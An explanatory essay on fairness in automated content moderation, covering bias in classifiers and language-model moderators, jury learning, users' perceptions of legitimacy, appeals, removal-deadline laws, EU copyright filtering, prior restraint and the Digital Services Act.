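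The systems agreed poorly with the community's majority. Across all three slurs, Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service were more accurate than that, and only after the prompt included an explanation of the difference between reclaiming a slur and attacking someone with it. Nearly every system did worst on the racist slur, where agreement was around or below chance.

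One moderation model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use. That is a good reason not to use it for social media posts, but its makers designed it mainly to check conversations with chatbots. The comparison may also be unfair to some of the other models, because the annotators had to assume that the writer belonged to the group, while the basic prompt gave the models only a definition of the task. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the models' lack of information about the writer. Such information has helped GPT-4o in other tests.

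Chance and Chang's results show that a model can perform well on average and still perform poorly for a particular community, and that a company that has replaced its classifiers with a language model still has to test for the old biases. The models they tested are well behind the best of 2026, so the results don't show how Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2 would perform.

### Languages

A platform can also treat people unequally because of the language they write in. Perspective covered 18 languages, but Hartmann and colleagues' review cites a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. At any threshold between those scores, the service would have protected English speakers from the insult but not Hindi speakers. By contrast, Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages.

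Neumann and colleagues list weaker performance outside English as one reason few companies yet let language models moderate independently. They add that people expect this problem to become negligible as models improve. They also cite *Think Outside the Data* (2025), by Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, which examines colonial biases and systemic issues, beyond missing data, in how companies moderate low-resource languages (those with little text available for training). Collecting more text won't solve the problem if it is partly institutional.

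Meta says that its newest systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, can adapt to regional code words, slang and the meanings of emoji, and can increase capacity in any language as needed. This could be a large gain in fairness, because speakers of a language with no trained reviewers may have no protection without a model, even an imperfect one.

But the 98% figure measures coverage, and a system can cover a language while making many more mistakes in it than in others. Meta's overall averages would hide such a gap, and some of its employees have complained of one. The 98% is also a share of people, not languages, so it could leave out many small languages.

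Hartmann and colleagues' review recommends validating performance in every supported language and publishing the results for each one. The cost would be modest for a company of Meta's size. One study of Twitter found that an average of 0.7% of posts were hateful. At that rate, a random sample would need roughly 14,300 posts to include about 100 hateful ones, so covering 100 languages would mean labelling 1.43 million posts. With three labellers per post and ten seconds per label, that is about 12,000 hours of work, or six people for a year. Finding and training native speakers of 100 languages would be harder than paying them. A small forum could not do this, but it could ask its supplier for the figures.

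### Equally accurate models that disagree

Equally accurate classifiers can disagree about particular posts, as equally accurate prompts did in the Spotify test. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained a toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the order in which the model sees the examples. They discarded five versions that performed worse and compared the other 35.

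At least two of the 35 models disagreed on 34% of the test texts. That figure makes the problem look large because one model disagreeing with the rest is enough for a text to count, and adding more models could only raise the percentage. A randomly chosen pair disagreed on 8.3% of the texts. Where there was any disagreement, the typical split was about 30 models to five. A second classifier gave conflicting decisions on 24% of texts, with an average pair disagreeing on 6.9%.

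The researchers used deliberately difficult texts, so ordinary posts would probably cause less disagreement. But the models also disagreed about some texts on which every human annotator agreed, so difficulty for people doesn't explain all of the disagreement. The arbitrariness affected texts on LGBTQ topics more often than texts labelled as hostile to women or to men. Two groups could therefore have the same false positive rate while decisions about one depended more on the random seed.

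Gomez and colleagues compare such a system to a judge who flips coins. The comparison fits the training of the model better than its daily use, because once a platform has chosen a version, that version will normally give the same text the same answer every time. But if many sites rent the same version, a user whose way of writing it happens to misclassify will face the same errors on all of them.

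A platform could train several versions and combine their outputs by vote, which makes the result depend less on any one seed but multiplies the computation required. It could also send posts to a reviewer when the versions disagree. If many versions are equally accurate, the platform can choose the one whose errors fall most evenly across groups. Gomez and colleagues cite earlier work that does this. This approach requires extra training and testing but sacrifices little or no accuracy, so a company that has never looked for a fairer version has a weak excuse for keeping an unfair one.

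### What the other remedies cost

The most direct way to equalise false positive rates is to set a different threshold for each group. In the opening example, a higher threshold for group B would reduce its wrongful removals but also leave up more violations, some of which may target members of the same group. Software can usually tell from the text which group a post is about, but to set thresholds by the author's group, the platform has to know or guess the author's race or religion, then treat identical words differently depending on who wrote them.

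Better labels avoid this when the software runs, but labellers need to know the dialect. Sap and colleagues' experiment suggests that even a short note helps. However, labellers told to make allowances may also excuse real abuse in AAE, leaving its targets with less protection.

A platform that uses a language model can try changing the prompt. In Chance and Chang's test, explaining reclaimed slurs improved the results of four systems but made Llama 3.1 and another general model worse. For ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, adding a sentence that said reclaimed language was allowed raised the F1 score for recognising reclaimed uses from 0.45 to 0.64. But the model's estimated probability of a violation fell for attacks too, by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.13 for reclaimed uses. Chance and Chang conclude that the model became more lenient without getting better at telling the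 two apart. This seems slightly harsh, since the fall was about twice as large for reclaimed uses, but the change would also let more attacks through.

Changing a model's internal calculations may work better than giving it instructions. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* describes activation steering, which identifies a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to dialect and adds it while the model runs. This shifted the models' preference further towards AAE than prompting or a light form of retraining did. It requires no training, but it does require access to the inside of the model, which a site renting a closed service doesn't have. It also hasn't yet been shown to reduce wrongful removals.

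Software could instead take account of who is speaking and to whom. In their review, Hartmann and colleagues say any successor to Perspective should accept such information, but warn that collecting it creates privacy risks for the people least able to bear them. In an essay on the survey of removals, Haimson suggests specialised tools for particular marginalised groups. These could be more accurate than a general model, but someone would have to build and maintain one for each group, and small groups might wait a long time for theirs.

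### Human reviewers are biased too

Replacing the software with people would not remove these biases, because much of the bias in Sap and colleagues' classifiers came from human labellers. A contractor who has never heard AAE is likely to misread it in the same way. *Who Gets Flagged?*, an experiment on bias in user reports, notes that professional moderators admit to mistakes and that personal bias can affect their judgment. Bias can also affect which content reaches reviewers. When a platform waits for user reports before acting, as Meta now does for less severe violations, a group that many users dislike may face more scrutiny than others for the same behaviour.

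One clear advantage of software over human reviewers is that outsiders can test it thoroughly. Hartmann and colleagues, who audited five services, repeated two of their three experiments a few months later and got consistent results. Nobody could give a company's reviewers millions of paired sentences that are identical except for the name of a group. Once a test finds a bias in software, developers can also correct it everywhere at once, while retraining thousands of reviewers is slow and uncertain.

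That advantage helps only if companies use it. Jigsaw's researchers explained in 2017 why the word "gay" raised toxicity scores and published a method for reducing the problem with few resources. In 2024 the word still made commercial services more likely to flag harmless posts.

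## Fair rules and fair process: whose judgment the system applies

Gorwa and colleagues argue that even a classifier that made no mistakes for any group, dialect or language would affect groups unequally. Software that detects offensive speech needs a definition of offence, and any definition a company picks will block more of some groups' posts, or allow more attacks on some groups, than another definition would.

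Error rates can't reveal this because they only measure departures from the rule. A system that makes no errors passes every test of group fairness, whatever the rule is.

### "White men" and "black children"

In 2017 the journalists Julia Angwin and Hannes Grassegger reported on Facebook's internal guidelines, which banned attacks on people for protected characteristics such as race or sex. A group defined by two protected characteristics was also protected, so reviewers had to remove attacks on "white men". A group defined by one protected characteristic and one unprotected one, such as age, was not protected, so attacks on "black children" could stay up.

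The rule treated every race alike, since "white children" had no protection either. Gorwa and colleagues say Facebook intended this to be fair. They blame the rule's failure on the social position of the policy staff, who didn't account for the way racial discrimination harms some groups more than others, or for the way disadvantages combine.

If a platform's rules banned attacks on white men but allowed attacks on black children, a perfect classifier would remove all of the former and none of the latter. Its measured recall would still be 100%, because the attacks on black children broke no rule. A less accurate classifier would remove some of those attacks by mistake, so improving it would make things worse for black children.

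Gorwa and colleagues conclude that it may be misguided to force the problems of moderation into the framework of algorithmic fairness. They draw on a 2019 critique by Anna Lauren Hoffmann to argue that work on fairness often misses broader structural issues and can overlook wider patterns of harm. A company that only compares error rates between groups would not discover a problem with how it defines a protected group.

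A defender of automation can reply that this is an objection to the rule, and that human reviewers enforced it too. That seems right. Unequal effects don't prove a rule unjust, since a ban on threats mostly affects people who make threats. But the company needs reasons for the rule that it could defend to the people it disadvantages, and Facebook would have struggled to explain to a black family why their children's age cancelled the protection for their race. Error rates are still worth measuring, because good rules also need competent enforcement.

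Gorwa and colleagues worry that software can entrench an unjust rule quickly, worldwide and in a form that outsiders can't inspect. Human reviewers who keep leaving up attacks on children under such a rule may at least complain to a supervisor. But once the company accepts that a rule is bad, it can correct software more quickly than it can correct reviewers.

### Men's labels and women's labels

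A written rule still leaves much to the judgment of the people who label the training examples. *Like trainer, like bot?* (Binns, Veale and colleagues, 2017) tested how much it matters who those people are. The study used comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, each rated for toxicity by ten online workers. About 56% of the workers were men and 29% were women, and the rest didn't say or gave another answer. The researchers trained ten classifiers on men's ratings, ten on women's and ten on a balanced mix.

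| | Toxic comments caught, by men's ratings | Toxic comments caught, by women's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers trained on men's ratings | 46% | 42% |
| Classifiers trained on women's ratings | 47% | 43% |

Changing who trained the classifier made a difference of one percentage point, while changing whose ratings counted as correct made a difference of four. Even the classifiers trained on women's ratings did worse by women's standards. One likely reason is that the women agreed with one another slightly less than the men did, which makes their collective judgment harder to predict. (The paper's text describes the gap as more false positives for women, but these figures are about missed comments, and the classifiers did about equally well on harmless ones.)

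These differences are small, and Binns and colleagues chose gender because the data made it easy to study, not to show anything general about men and women. But the result does count against the simple remedy of hiring labellers from a neglected group, since that doesn't guarantee the software will reproduce the group's judgment. Mixing the labels seems more promising, because the classifiers trained on the balanced mix caught more toxic comments by all three standards.

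Binns and colleagues conclude that no classifier can be neutral. Even if every labeller agreed, the software would apply past standards to future speech. They also think no formula can settle how much weight each viewpoint should get. A support group may reasonably want one strict standard for everyone. A debating forum that wants more varied members could find out why people leave. It should first reduce false positives if they leave because moderators delete their comments, or false negatives if they leave because of insults.

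### Choosing a jury

Most classifiers learn the majority's view, so nobody has to decide openly whose view should count. With jury learning, a forum has to make that decision by picking a simulated jury. Gordon and colleagues built their version from 107,620 social media comments. Five people from a pool of 17,280 rated each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), and everyone in the pool also gave their gender, race, politics and other details.

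A model learns from this data to predict how each person in the pool would rate a new comment. A forum's operator then describes who should fill the 12 seats on a jury, for example four Black women and eight people of any background. The software draws people who fit, predicts their ratings and averages them. It does this 100 times and takes the median jury's average as the verdict. The comment counts as toxic if that average is 1 or more. The operator can also see how many of the 100 juries would have decided differently.

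The choice of seats can easily decide a case. In an invented example, members of group A would rate a comment 0.6 on average and members of group B would rate it 1.6. With $n$ members of group B on the jury, the average is

$$\frac{0.6(12-n) + 1.6n}{12} = 0.6 + \frac{n}{12}$$

With four members of group B, the average is 0.93 and the comment stays up, but with five it is 1.02 and the forum removes it. The software can find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict on any comment.

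The method predicts individuals' ratings much better than a standard classifier, with an average error of 0.61 rather than 0.90 on the five-point scale. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given people's groups but not their past ratings still had an error of 0.81. Group membership alone therefore accounts for only about a third of the improvement, so choosing jurors by race or gender is only a rough way to choose which opinions are represented.

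Gordon and colleagues asked moderators, mostly from the chat service Discord, to design juries, and analysed 16 of these. The original labellers were 74% white, so a 12-person jury that matched them would have about nine white members. The moderators instead gave about nine seats to people who weren't white. These juries changed 14% of decisions, mostly on divisive comments.

### Who should pick the jurors?

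In Gordon and colleagues' design, the operator picks the jury. The researchers acknowledge that an operator could deliberately leave out a group, and that racist jurors would produce a racist classifier. A company could also blame the jury for decisions the company had arranged.

The people a comment targets could choose instead. That would work well for the woman who greets her friend with a slur, because members of the targeted group are the most likely to recognise the affection. But a jury made up only of believers might remove criticism of their religion that other people, including former believers, have good reason to make.

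A random draw from all users would prevent anyone from stacking the jury, but it would often leave small groups unrepresented. If a group makes up 5% of users, more than half of 12-person juries would include none of its members.

American courts let both sides argue over who sits on a jury. Gordon and colleagues similarly suggest that operators publish the make-up of their juries, let people challenge it and let anyone try out a different one. For a forum, it is probably best for members to agree on the seats in advance and reserve some for whichever group a comment is about. No jury chosen this way could speak for all of Facebook's users. But a company that hires labellers has in effect already chosen a jury, and it could at least publish who is on it.

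Simulated jurors can't listen to the person who wrote the comment or to one another, no matter how the system selects them. This is a limitation because people often care as much about being heard as about who decides.

### Whose decisions people accept

Procedural fairness is fairness in how someone reaches a decision, including whether they give reasons, treat like cases alike and hear the person affected. Researchers who study courts have found that people are more willing to obey an authority they see as legitimate, even when it rules against them. Some of the professionals Blackwell interviewed hope platforms can earn the same acceptance. One said users don't have to agree with every decision if the process is defensible.

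*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) tested this hope with 93 American Facebook users. Each participant saw four real posts, drawn from nine that people strongly disagreed about. The researchers randomly varied whether they said Facebook had removed a post or left it up, and whether they said the decision came from a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants then answered five questions, such as whether they trusted the process and whether Facebook should keep using it, for a total score between 5 and 25.

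| | Legitimacy score compared with the average | Named most trustworthy | Named least trustworthy | Named most impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | +1.1 | 41% | 9% | 28% |
| Contractor | +0.1 | 14% | 35% | 9% |
| Jury of users | −0.6 | 28% | 27% | 18% |
| Algorithm | −0.7 | 30% | 34% | 51% |

The expert panel did significantly better than the algorithm and the jury. The other differences were too small to be sure of. Pan and colleagues had expected people to prefer juries, but many participants thought other users would vote for their own opinions. Half of them considered the algorithm the most impartial process, yet a third trusted it least, often because they thought it couldn't understand language as people do.

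Whether participants agreed with the decision mattered much more than who made it. Each step up a five-point agreement scale raised the score by almost 1.9 points, about as much as replacing the algorithm with the expert panel. Going from complete disagreement to complete agreement raised it by 7.4 points.

The choice of posts probably exaggerates this effect, since people would have agreed about most spam. The participants were also bystanders, and someone whose own post was removed may care more about the process. Even so, a company can't expect a better process to win over people who think its decisions are wrong.

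Other research is divided on how users judge human and automated moderators. *SoK* (2022), a survey of the field, cites one study in which users found human moderation fairer and less biased, and another in which they found algorithms less biased and more transparent. Companies therefore have no clear reason to prefer either based on public opinion.

Perceived legitimacy is also a poor substitute for actual legitimacy. Pan and colleagues told participants very little about the panel, and one of them asked, "what are the experts experts in?" Most participants gave it the benefit of the doubt. A company could gain the same trust by appointing impressive people to a panel that decides nothing important.

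### Appeals and explanations

Letting people appeal automated decisions may not improve how they see those decisions. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) compared several forms of appeal with no appeal in a large online experiment. None of them made the decisions seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or gave users a greater sense of control.

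Participants' written appeals help explain why. Some disputed the decision, but others objected to automation, the system's inconsistency or the whole aim of moderating content, and reviewing a single post again can't resolve those objections.

*Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook required people to use their real names, and its software repeatedly suspended Native Americans whose surnames it flagged as fake. Many appealed. One user, Lance Brown Eyes, got his name back, but the software kept suspending others until the community took the story to the press. The researchers then held nine design workshops with 33 people from groups that moderation has often harmed, including people of colour, LGBTQ people and artists. Participants' ideas centred on representation in decisions, better communication and more compassion.

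Some users doubt that anyone considers their appeals properly. *'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* (Are, 2025) studied people who had lost posts or accounts, including activists, sex workers and sex educators. It found that loopholes in the automated appeals made discrimination possible.

Despite these problems, appeals are worth keeping. They have restored tens of millions of posts and accounts in the EU, whether or not users felt better about the process. But they should also inform changes to the rules. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any resulting rule changes. With such a register, Facebook's critics could have pointed to many appeals involving Native American names.

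Explanations may help users more than the appeal form does. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, found that clear guidelines and helpful feedback on Reddit were associated with better attitudes about fairness and more willingness to post again. Large language models could reduce the work of writing such feedback. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes using a model to draft reasons for human experts to use in hard cases. A second model could check moderators' explanations for vagueness or rudeness before users see them.

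But people may not welcome explanations from a machine. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), researchers had chatbots talk with Reddit users who had posted toxic comments. Several users found the bots annoying or condescending, and one asked whether the bot's purpose was to make him angry. Another thought unpaid moderators lacked the time to moderate and wanted AI to do it, with a person to hear appeals. These few remarks can't show how common either view is, but they suggest that a long lecture on civility from a model, even a well-written one, will do a platform little good.

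### Rules written for a machine

Volunteer communities have an advantage over Facebook here, because the people who make the rules are also subject to them. Neumann and colleagues argue that this advantage could weaken under policy-as-prompt, in which a language model applies written rules directly.

Volunteers write guidelines, apply them, argue about difficult cases and revise the guidelines in response. If a model applies the rules, the volunteers get less practice and gradually get worse at judging what members mean. They also see fewer of the cases that would prompt a revision. When they do revise a rule, they may word it to suit the model, so the community's standards come to depend partly on what current software can handle. Some moderators may also keep the model's prompt secret to make it harder to evade, and members then can't see the rules applied to them.

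Neumann and colleagues expect a similar loss at large companies, where policy staff now test drafts with moderators and outside experts. They conclude that models should only assist human decisions or supplement human deliberation, because a model can't take responsibility for what it does.

Their paper makes an argument without new data, so it can't show whether volunteers lose their skills, or how quickly. The mechanism is plausible, though, and the loss would be serious. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, notes that volunteers develop norms and resolve conflicts as well as enforce rules.

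The argument gives too little weight to communities that can barely moderate at all. *Altruism as Infrastructure* (2026), which examines a volunteer-run Facebook group in Bangladeshi higher education, cites interviews with 26 Facebook group moderators whose tools had not kept up with the size of their groups, as well as research in which moderators left mainly because of conflict with fellow moderators. Deliberation has drawbacks too, and it can't continue in a forum whose last volunteers have quit after a quarrel.

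For such a forum, a prompt may even increase members' influence. Few small communities had the resources to train a classifier on their own standards, so those that wanted automation had to accept someone else's standards. Now they can write their own rules and have a model follow them, if the model is good enough. *Altruism as Infrastructure* cites an early test in which GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, applied the rules of some Reddit communities well and others badly, for no clear reason. Newer models are probably better, but each community would still need to test one on its own past decisions.

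The same review reports that moderators who used automated tools cared less about accuracy than about keeping the final say. That fits Neumann and colleagues' recommendation, which needn't take much time to follow. Suppose three volunteers run a forum with 2,000 comments a day. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take over five and a half hours. If a model picks out 100 doubtful comments, the volunteers can decide on those in about 17 minutes. Reading another 50 chosen at random from the rest would take about eight minutes, show them some of what the model misses, and keep them in touch with how members talk. If they also post each change to the prompt where members can object to it, the community keeps most of the practice and influence that Neumann and colleagues fear it will lose.

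## Transparency, appeal and the law

Volunteers who change their forum's moderation prompt can post the new wording and hear objections the same day. Facebook's users have no comparable say, so their protection depends largely on law. Some laws encourage automated moderation by requiring platforms to remove material so quickly or thoroughly that software is the obvious way to comply. Others, which may apply to the same company, constrain it by requiring platforms to disclose what their software does, explain its decisions and let people contest them.

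### Deadlines and what starts the clock

Germany's NetzDG required large social networks to remove evidently unlawful posts within 24 hours and usually gave them a week to remove other unlawful posts, with fines of up to €50 million. Germany repealed most of the law in 2024, once the DSA applied across the EU, but removal deadlines have spread to other countries.

| Law | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
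|---|---|---|
| EU terrorist content regulation, applied since June 2022 | A removal order from a national authority | One hour |
| India's IT rules, as amended in February 2026 | A court order or government notice | Three hours, down from 36 |
| The same Indian rules | A complaint about an intimate image | Two hours, down from 24 |
| Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 | A removal notice from the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator | 24 hours |
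| US Take It Down Act, binding on platforms since May 2026 | A request from someone shown in an intimate image published without consent, including a fake made with AI | 48 hours |
| UK Online Safety Act 2023 | The platform learns of illegal content | "Swiftly", with no number of hours |

An order under the EU's one-hour rule for terrorist content identifies a particular item, so the platform needs someone on duty to remove it rather than a classifier to find it. The shortest deadline therefore doesn't necessarily create the most pressure to automate. Platforms that terrorists have repeatedly used must also take their own measures against such content, but the regulation doesn't allow authorities to require automated tools.

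Deadlines that start when a user complains are harder to meet with human reviewers than with software, because complaints come in bursts. If a platform normally gets 4,000 complaints an hour and each takes one minute to review, it needs 67 reviewers on duty. If it then gets 40,000 in one hour, it needs about 92 reviewers to clear the extra 36,000 in 24 hours while keeping up with the normal flow, or about 367 to clear them in two hours. Few companies will pay to keep the additional 275 reviewers on duty between bursts if software could do the work.

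The Take It Down Act also requires platforms to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies of a reported image, a task that suits matching software. It protects a platform that removes an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful, and it gives the person who posted the image no right of appeal. A cautious company will therefore remove nearly everything people ask it to. That may be the right result for real intimate images, but someone could use the same procedure to remove a lawful picture.

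In Britain, the regulator Ofcom has issued codes that recommend hash matching for child abuse images on certain services, including large ones where the risk is significant. A company may protect users in some other way, but following the codes counts as complying with the law, so most lawyers would advise it to use hash matching.

Courts have also added some pressure. Vargas Penagos (2025), in *The digital prior restraint*, traces how the European Court of Human Rights has moved back and forth. In 2015 it upheld the liability of Delfi, an Estonian news site that had a word filter but left hateful comments up for six weeks. Two dissenting judges warned that the ruling would lead to constant monitoring. The following year the court ruled for a Hungarian site, saying that expecting it to foresee unlawful comments would demand "excessive and impracticable forethought". In 2023 it called some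 moderation after posting, or automatic filtering, "desirable" for clearly unlawful comments, even before anyone complains.

Supporters of compulsory screening have a reasonable case. They hope it would make online discussion healthier and help limit the power of big technology companies (Bloch-Wehba, 2020, *Automation in Moderation*). The second hope seems optimistic, because such a law would have Meta make more decisions about speech, and make them faster, while smaller rivals may have to buy their filters from companies like Meta.

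### Copyright filters and Poland's challenge

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive makes large sharing services liable for protected works that their users upload without permission. To avoid liability, a service must make its best efforts to get a licence and to keep out works that copyright holders have identified. It must also take works down on request and try to stop them from returning.

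The directive never mentions upload filters, programs that check posts before publication. Andrus Ansip, then a vice-president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament that big platforms already used them and that the directive would at least let people contest removals. Thousands of people had protested (Verfassungsblog, 2023), and others, including the web's inventor Tim Berners-Lee, had warned against the plan.

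Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul parts of Article 17, which Poland said made filters unavoidable. In April 2022 the court refused, though it agreed with much of Poland's reasoning. It accepted that a service receiving huge numbers of uploads has to check them in advance, and that only automatic tools can do this. Kornelius (2023), in *Prior filtering obligations after Case C-401/19*, calls such duties de facto obligations. The court also held that checking uploads in advance limits freedom of expression.

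The EU's Court of Justice upheld Article 17 of the Copyright Directive because of its safeguards. Platforms may not use a filter that can't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads, and they don't have to block content if they would need to make their own independent assessment to establish that it is illegal. Copyright holders must first supply information about their works. Users keep their rights to quote, criticise and parody, and they can complain about a decision and have a person review it.

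Since matching software can't recognise parody, a service that blocked every match would break the law that led it to install the filter. Germany's version of the rules therefore presumes that certain short extracts, including up to 15 seconds of film or music, are lawful if users combine them with other material. Such uploads normally stay up during any dispute. A fixed limit is a crude test of fairness, as Burk and Cohen argued in 2001, but this one applies only until a person reviews the case. The court set no maximum error rate, so it remains uncertain how many lawful uploads a filter may block.

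### Would a better filter still be a prior restraint?

The Court of Justice treated the quality of a filter as crucial. Emma Llansó, then at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, disagreed with that approach in a 2020 article called *No Amount of "AI" in Content Moderation Will Solve Filtering's Prior-Restraint Problem*. She and three co-authors made a closely related case the same year in a working paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Content Moderation, and Freedom of Expression* (Llansó, van Hoboken and colleagues, 2020). The argument has five steps:

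1. An upload filter judges a post before anyone else can see it and blocks it if it fails.
2. Nobody has yet ruled that the post is unlawful, so blocking it is a prior restraint.
3. Prior restraints are objectionable because of when and how they happen, as well as because censors make mistakes.
4. Better AI makes fewer mistakes but doesn't change the timing or the procedure.
5. Better AI therefore can't remove the objection, and lawmakers shouldn't require filters.

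The first two steps are hard to dispute for a filter that blocks posts outright. The third draws on the history of book licensing. Vargas Penagos compares upload filters to the licensing systems that followed the invention of printing, when an official could refuse a book without hearing its author and might be punished for approving the wrong one. He cites the legal scholar Vincent Blasi for three faults in such systems. Speakers have to take the initiative to get permission or overturn a ban. The delay can destroy the value of news. Officials also have to guess what harm a publication would do, because it hasn't yet had any effect.

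The fourth step is weaker than it looks because accuracy affects at least two of those faults. When a lawful post passes the filter, it usually appears at once, so the person who posted it notices no delay and has nothing to appeal. If a filter never blocked a lawful post, only people with unlawful posts would have to wait or complain.

But two parts of the objection don't depend on the error rate. First, a filter can't observe events after a post's publication, which may determine, for example, whether the post incites violence. Second, outsiders can't check the claimed accuracy of a filter that blocks posts before publication, because only the user and the company know what the posts contained. When a platform takes down a published post, some readers may have seen it and can argue about the decision.

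Llansó and colleagues make an exception for spam, malicious software and child abuse material, where they say people have broadly accepted advance screening. So timing alone can't decide whether screening is acceptable. Perhaps the best explanation is that matching a known abuse image enforces a decision someone has already made, while a classifier or language model makes a new one. A European Parliament committee drew a similar distinction during the DSA negotiations when it proposed banning automated checks before publication, except to detect bots or content that a court or qualified staff had already found manifestly illegal. The argument against advance screening is strongest for the newest tools, because they can evaluate speech that nobody has seen before.

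The working paper also opposes compulsory automation because the technology of the time was "neither reliable nor effective". That reason is weaker now, because the paper dates from when OpenAI's GPT-2 was an advanced language model, and current systems are far better. Anyone who opposes filtering laws today should rely on objections that would still hold if the technology improved further.

### Private filters and state censors

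A company can reply that it isn't a state. The legal scholar Enrique Armijo argues that a platform's algorithmic moderation is protected speech under the First Amendment to the US Constitution. If so, the government can't regulate it, and users have no better claim against a decision by software than against one by a person. On this view, Meta's filtering is like a newspaper's rejection of a letter, which the writer can publish elsewhere. The US Supreme Court partly supported this view in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), reasoning that curating a feed can be protected expression. It left open how far that protection covers decisions by algorithms.

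Armijo still sees harm in advance filtering. He says it works much like a prior restraint, since users get no notice beforehand and no explanation an ordinary person could understand, and it inevitably blocks too much speech. So he wants users to have many of the procedural rights that the First Amendment requires when a government restricts speech.

Under European human rights law, according to Vargas Penagos, a private company's restriction can interfere with freedom of expression, and the state has a duty to protect people from undue interference. That duty does not let users enforce the European Convention on Human Rights directly against Meta. The convention allows some prior restraints, but since 1991 the European Court of Human Rights has required "the most careful scrutiny" of them. The American Convention on Human Rights, by contrast, bans prior censorship almost completely.

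The reply works for a spam filter that a company installs because its users hate spam, but it fails when a law makes the filter practically unavoidable. The restriction then results from the state's choice, even if Meta runs the software. EFF makes this point about duties to review everything before publication. It opposes them whether a law states them openly or imposes them in effect by making it too legally risky not to filter. Llansó and colleagues also prefer voluntary use with safeguards. They note that lawmakers may come to see refusing to filter as negligent, but that using filters without regard for their harms could be negligent too.

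### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA mostly lets platforms choose their tools and regulates how they use them. The main duties it sets for automated moderation follow, though small companies are exempt from several.

| Article | Rule |
|---|---|
| 8 | Authorities may not impose a general duty to monitor what users post |
| 14 | Terms of service must explain the moderation rules and tools, including decisions by algorithm and human review |
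| 15 | Public reports must describe automated tools, their purposes, their accuracy and possible error rates, and the safeguards |
| 16 | People must be able to report illegal content easily and learn what happened to the report, including whether software handled it |
| 17 | Affected users must get reasons, including whether software found or judged the post |
| 20 | Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which software may not make alone |
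| 21 | Users may take a dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision does not bind the platform |
| 24 | Platforms must send their statements of reasons to a public database |
| 42 | Very large platforms must report every six months and give accuracy figures for each official EU language |

Article 8 restricts only governments, so Meta may still scan everything voluntarily. The line between general and specific monitoring is less clear in practice than in law. A court can order a platform to look for one unlawful video without imposing a general duty, but the software then has to compare every user's uploaded videos with it.

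Article 20 requires a person to be involved in deciding a complaint, but it doesn't specify how long that person must spend or how freely they can disagree with the software. EU users have contested about 165 million decisions. At one minute each, reviewing them would take 2.75 million hours, or about 1,375 years of full-time work for one person. Large companies could afford that between them, but they could also have a model recommend an answer and give a reviewer five seconds to approve it. To tell whether reviewers affect the outcome, a regulator would need records of how often they overrule the model.

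Under Article 21, users can take disputes to bodies independent of the platform. A platform must deal with these bodies in good faith but can refuse to follow their decisions. Repeated losses can still embarrass a company, and users can also go to court.

### What the database of decisions reveals

The DSA's database is the largest public record of moderation. According to its records, software alone made roughly 1.6 billion of about 3.8 billion decisions (43%) in six months of 2026. Outsiders can use the database to compare platforms, rules and dates, and to see whether a company reports using software to find a post, judge it or both.

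They can't see the posts, so they can't tell whether any decision was right. The 43% doesn't measure difficulty either. A billion automated decisions about spam and shopping listings would raise that figure without affecting anyone's political speech.

The companies also fill in the forms themselves. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci audited 353 million records that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. They found that the platforms only partly followed its structure and that many records were inconsistent, with X's having the most inconsistencies. The database also didn't fully suit what platforms needed to report. Some of these faults may have come from a rushed start, and the EU has since standardised the reports that platforms publish separately. Still, two companies' automation rates may differ only because they interpret the form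 differently.

About 30% of the decisions that EU users contested were reversed, but this figure combines decisions by people with decisions by software. Separate reversal rates for people and software, among similar posts, would be more useful. Even then, a company might let software decide only the easy cases, which would make the software look more reliable than the staff who decide the rest.

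Meta's worldwide figures on nudity, which Vargas Penagos cites, show that the restoration of content depends largely on users appealing. In the last three months of 2024, Facebook acted on 66.6 million items for adult nudity and sexual activity. Users appealed 3.1 million of those decisions, and Facebook restored 1.3 million items as a result, about 42% of those appealed. It restored only 92,700 without an appeal. Together, these restorations made up about 2% of the items it had acted on. Users therefore bear the burden of initiative that Blasi identified in older forms of censorship.

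What a company discloses can also depend on which law requires the report. Vargas Penagos found that Meta did not mention upload filtering in its DSA reports of October 2024. In a separate report under the terrorism regulation, Meta disclosed that it used such filters for terrorist content. TikTok stated in its DSA report for the second half of 2024 that automated technology reviews uploads first. A reader comparing just the two companies' DSA reports might have concluded that only TikTok filtered uploads.

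### Decisions, systems and policies

"Transparency" can refer to three different kinds of information, and a company that provides one may still withhold the others.

| Transparency about | Typical information | What it lets an outsider check |
|---|---|---|
| A decision | The post, the rule, the reasons and whether software decided | Whether the platform applied its rule correctly in this case |
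| A system | Error rates by language and type of harm, the sample behind them, and access for auditors | How often the platform makes mistakes, and who suffers from them |
| A policy | The full rules, the instructions for labellers or models, the thresholds, and the reasons for them | Whether the rule and the chosen balance of errors are defensible |

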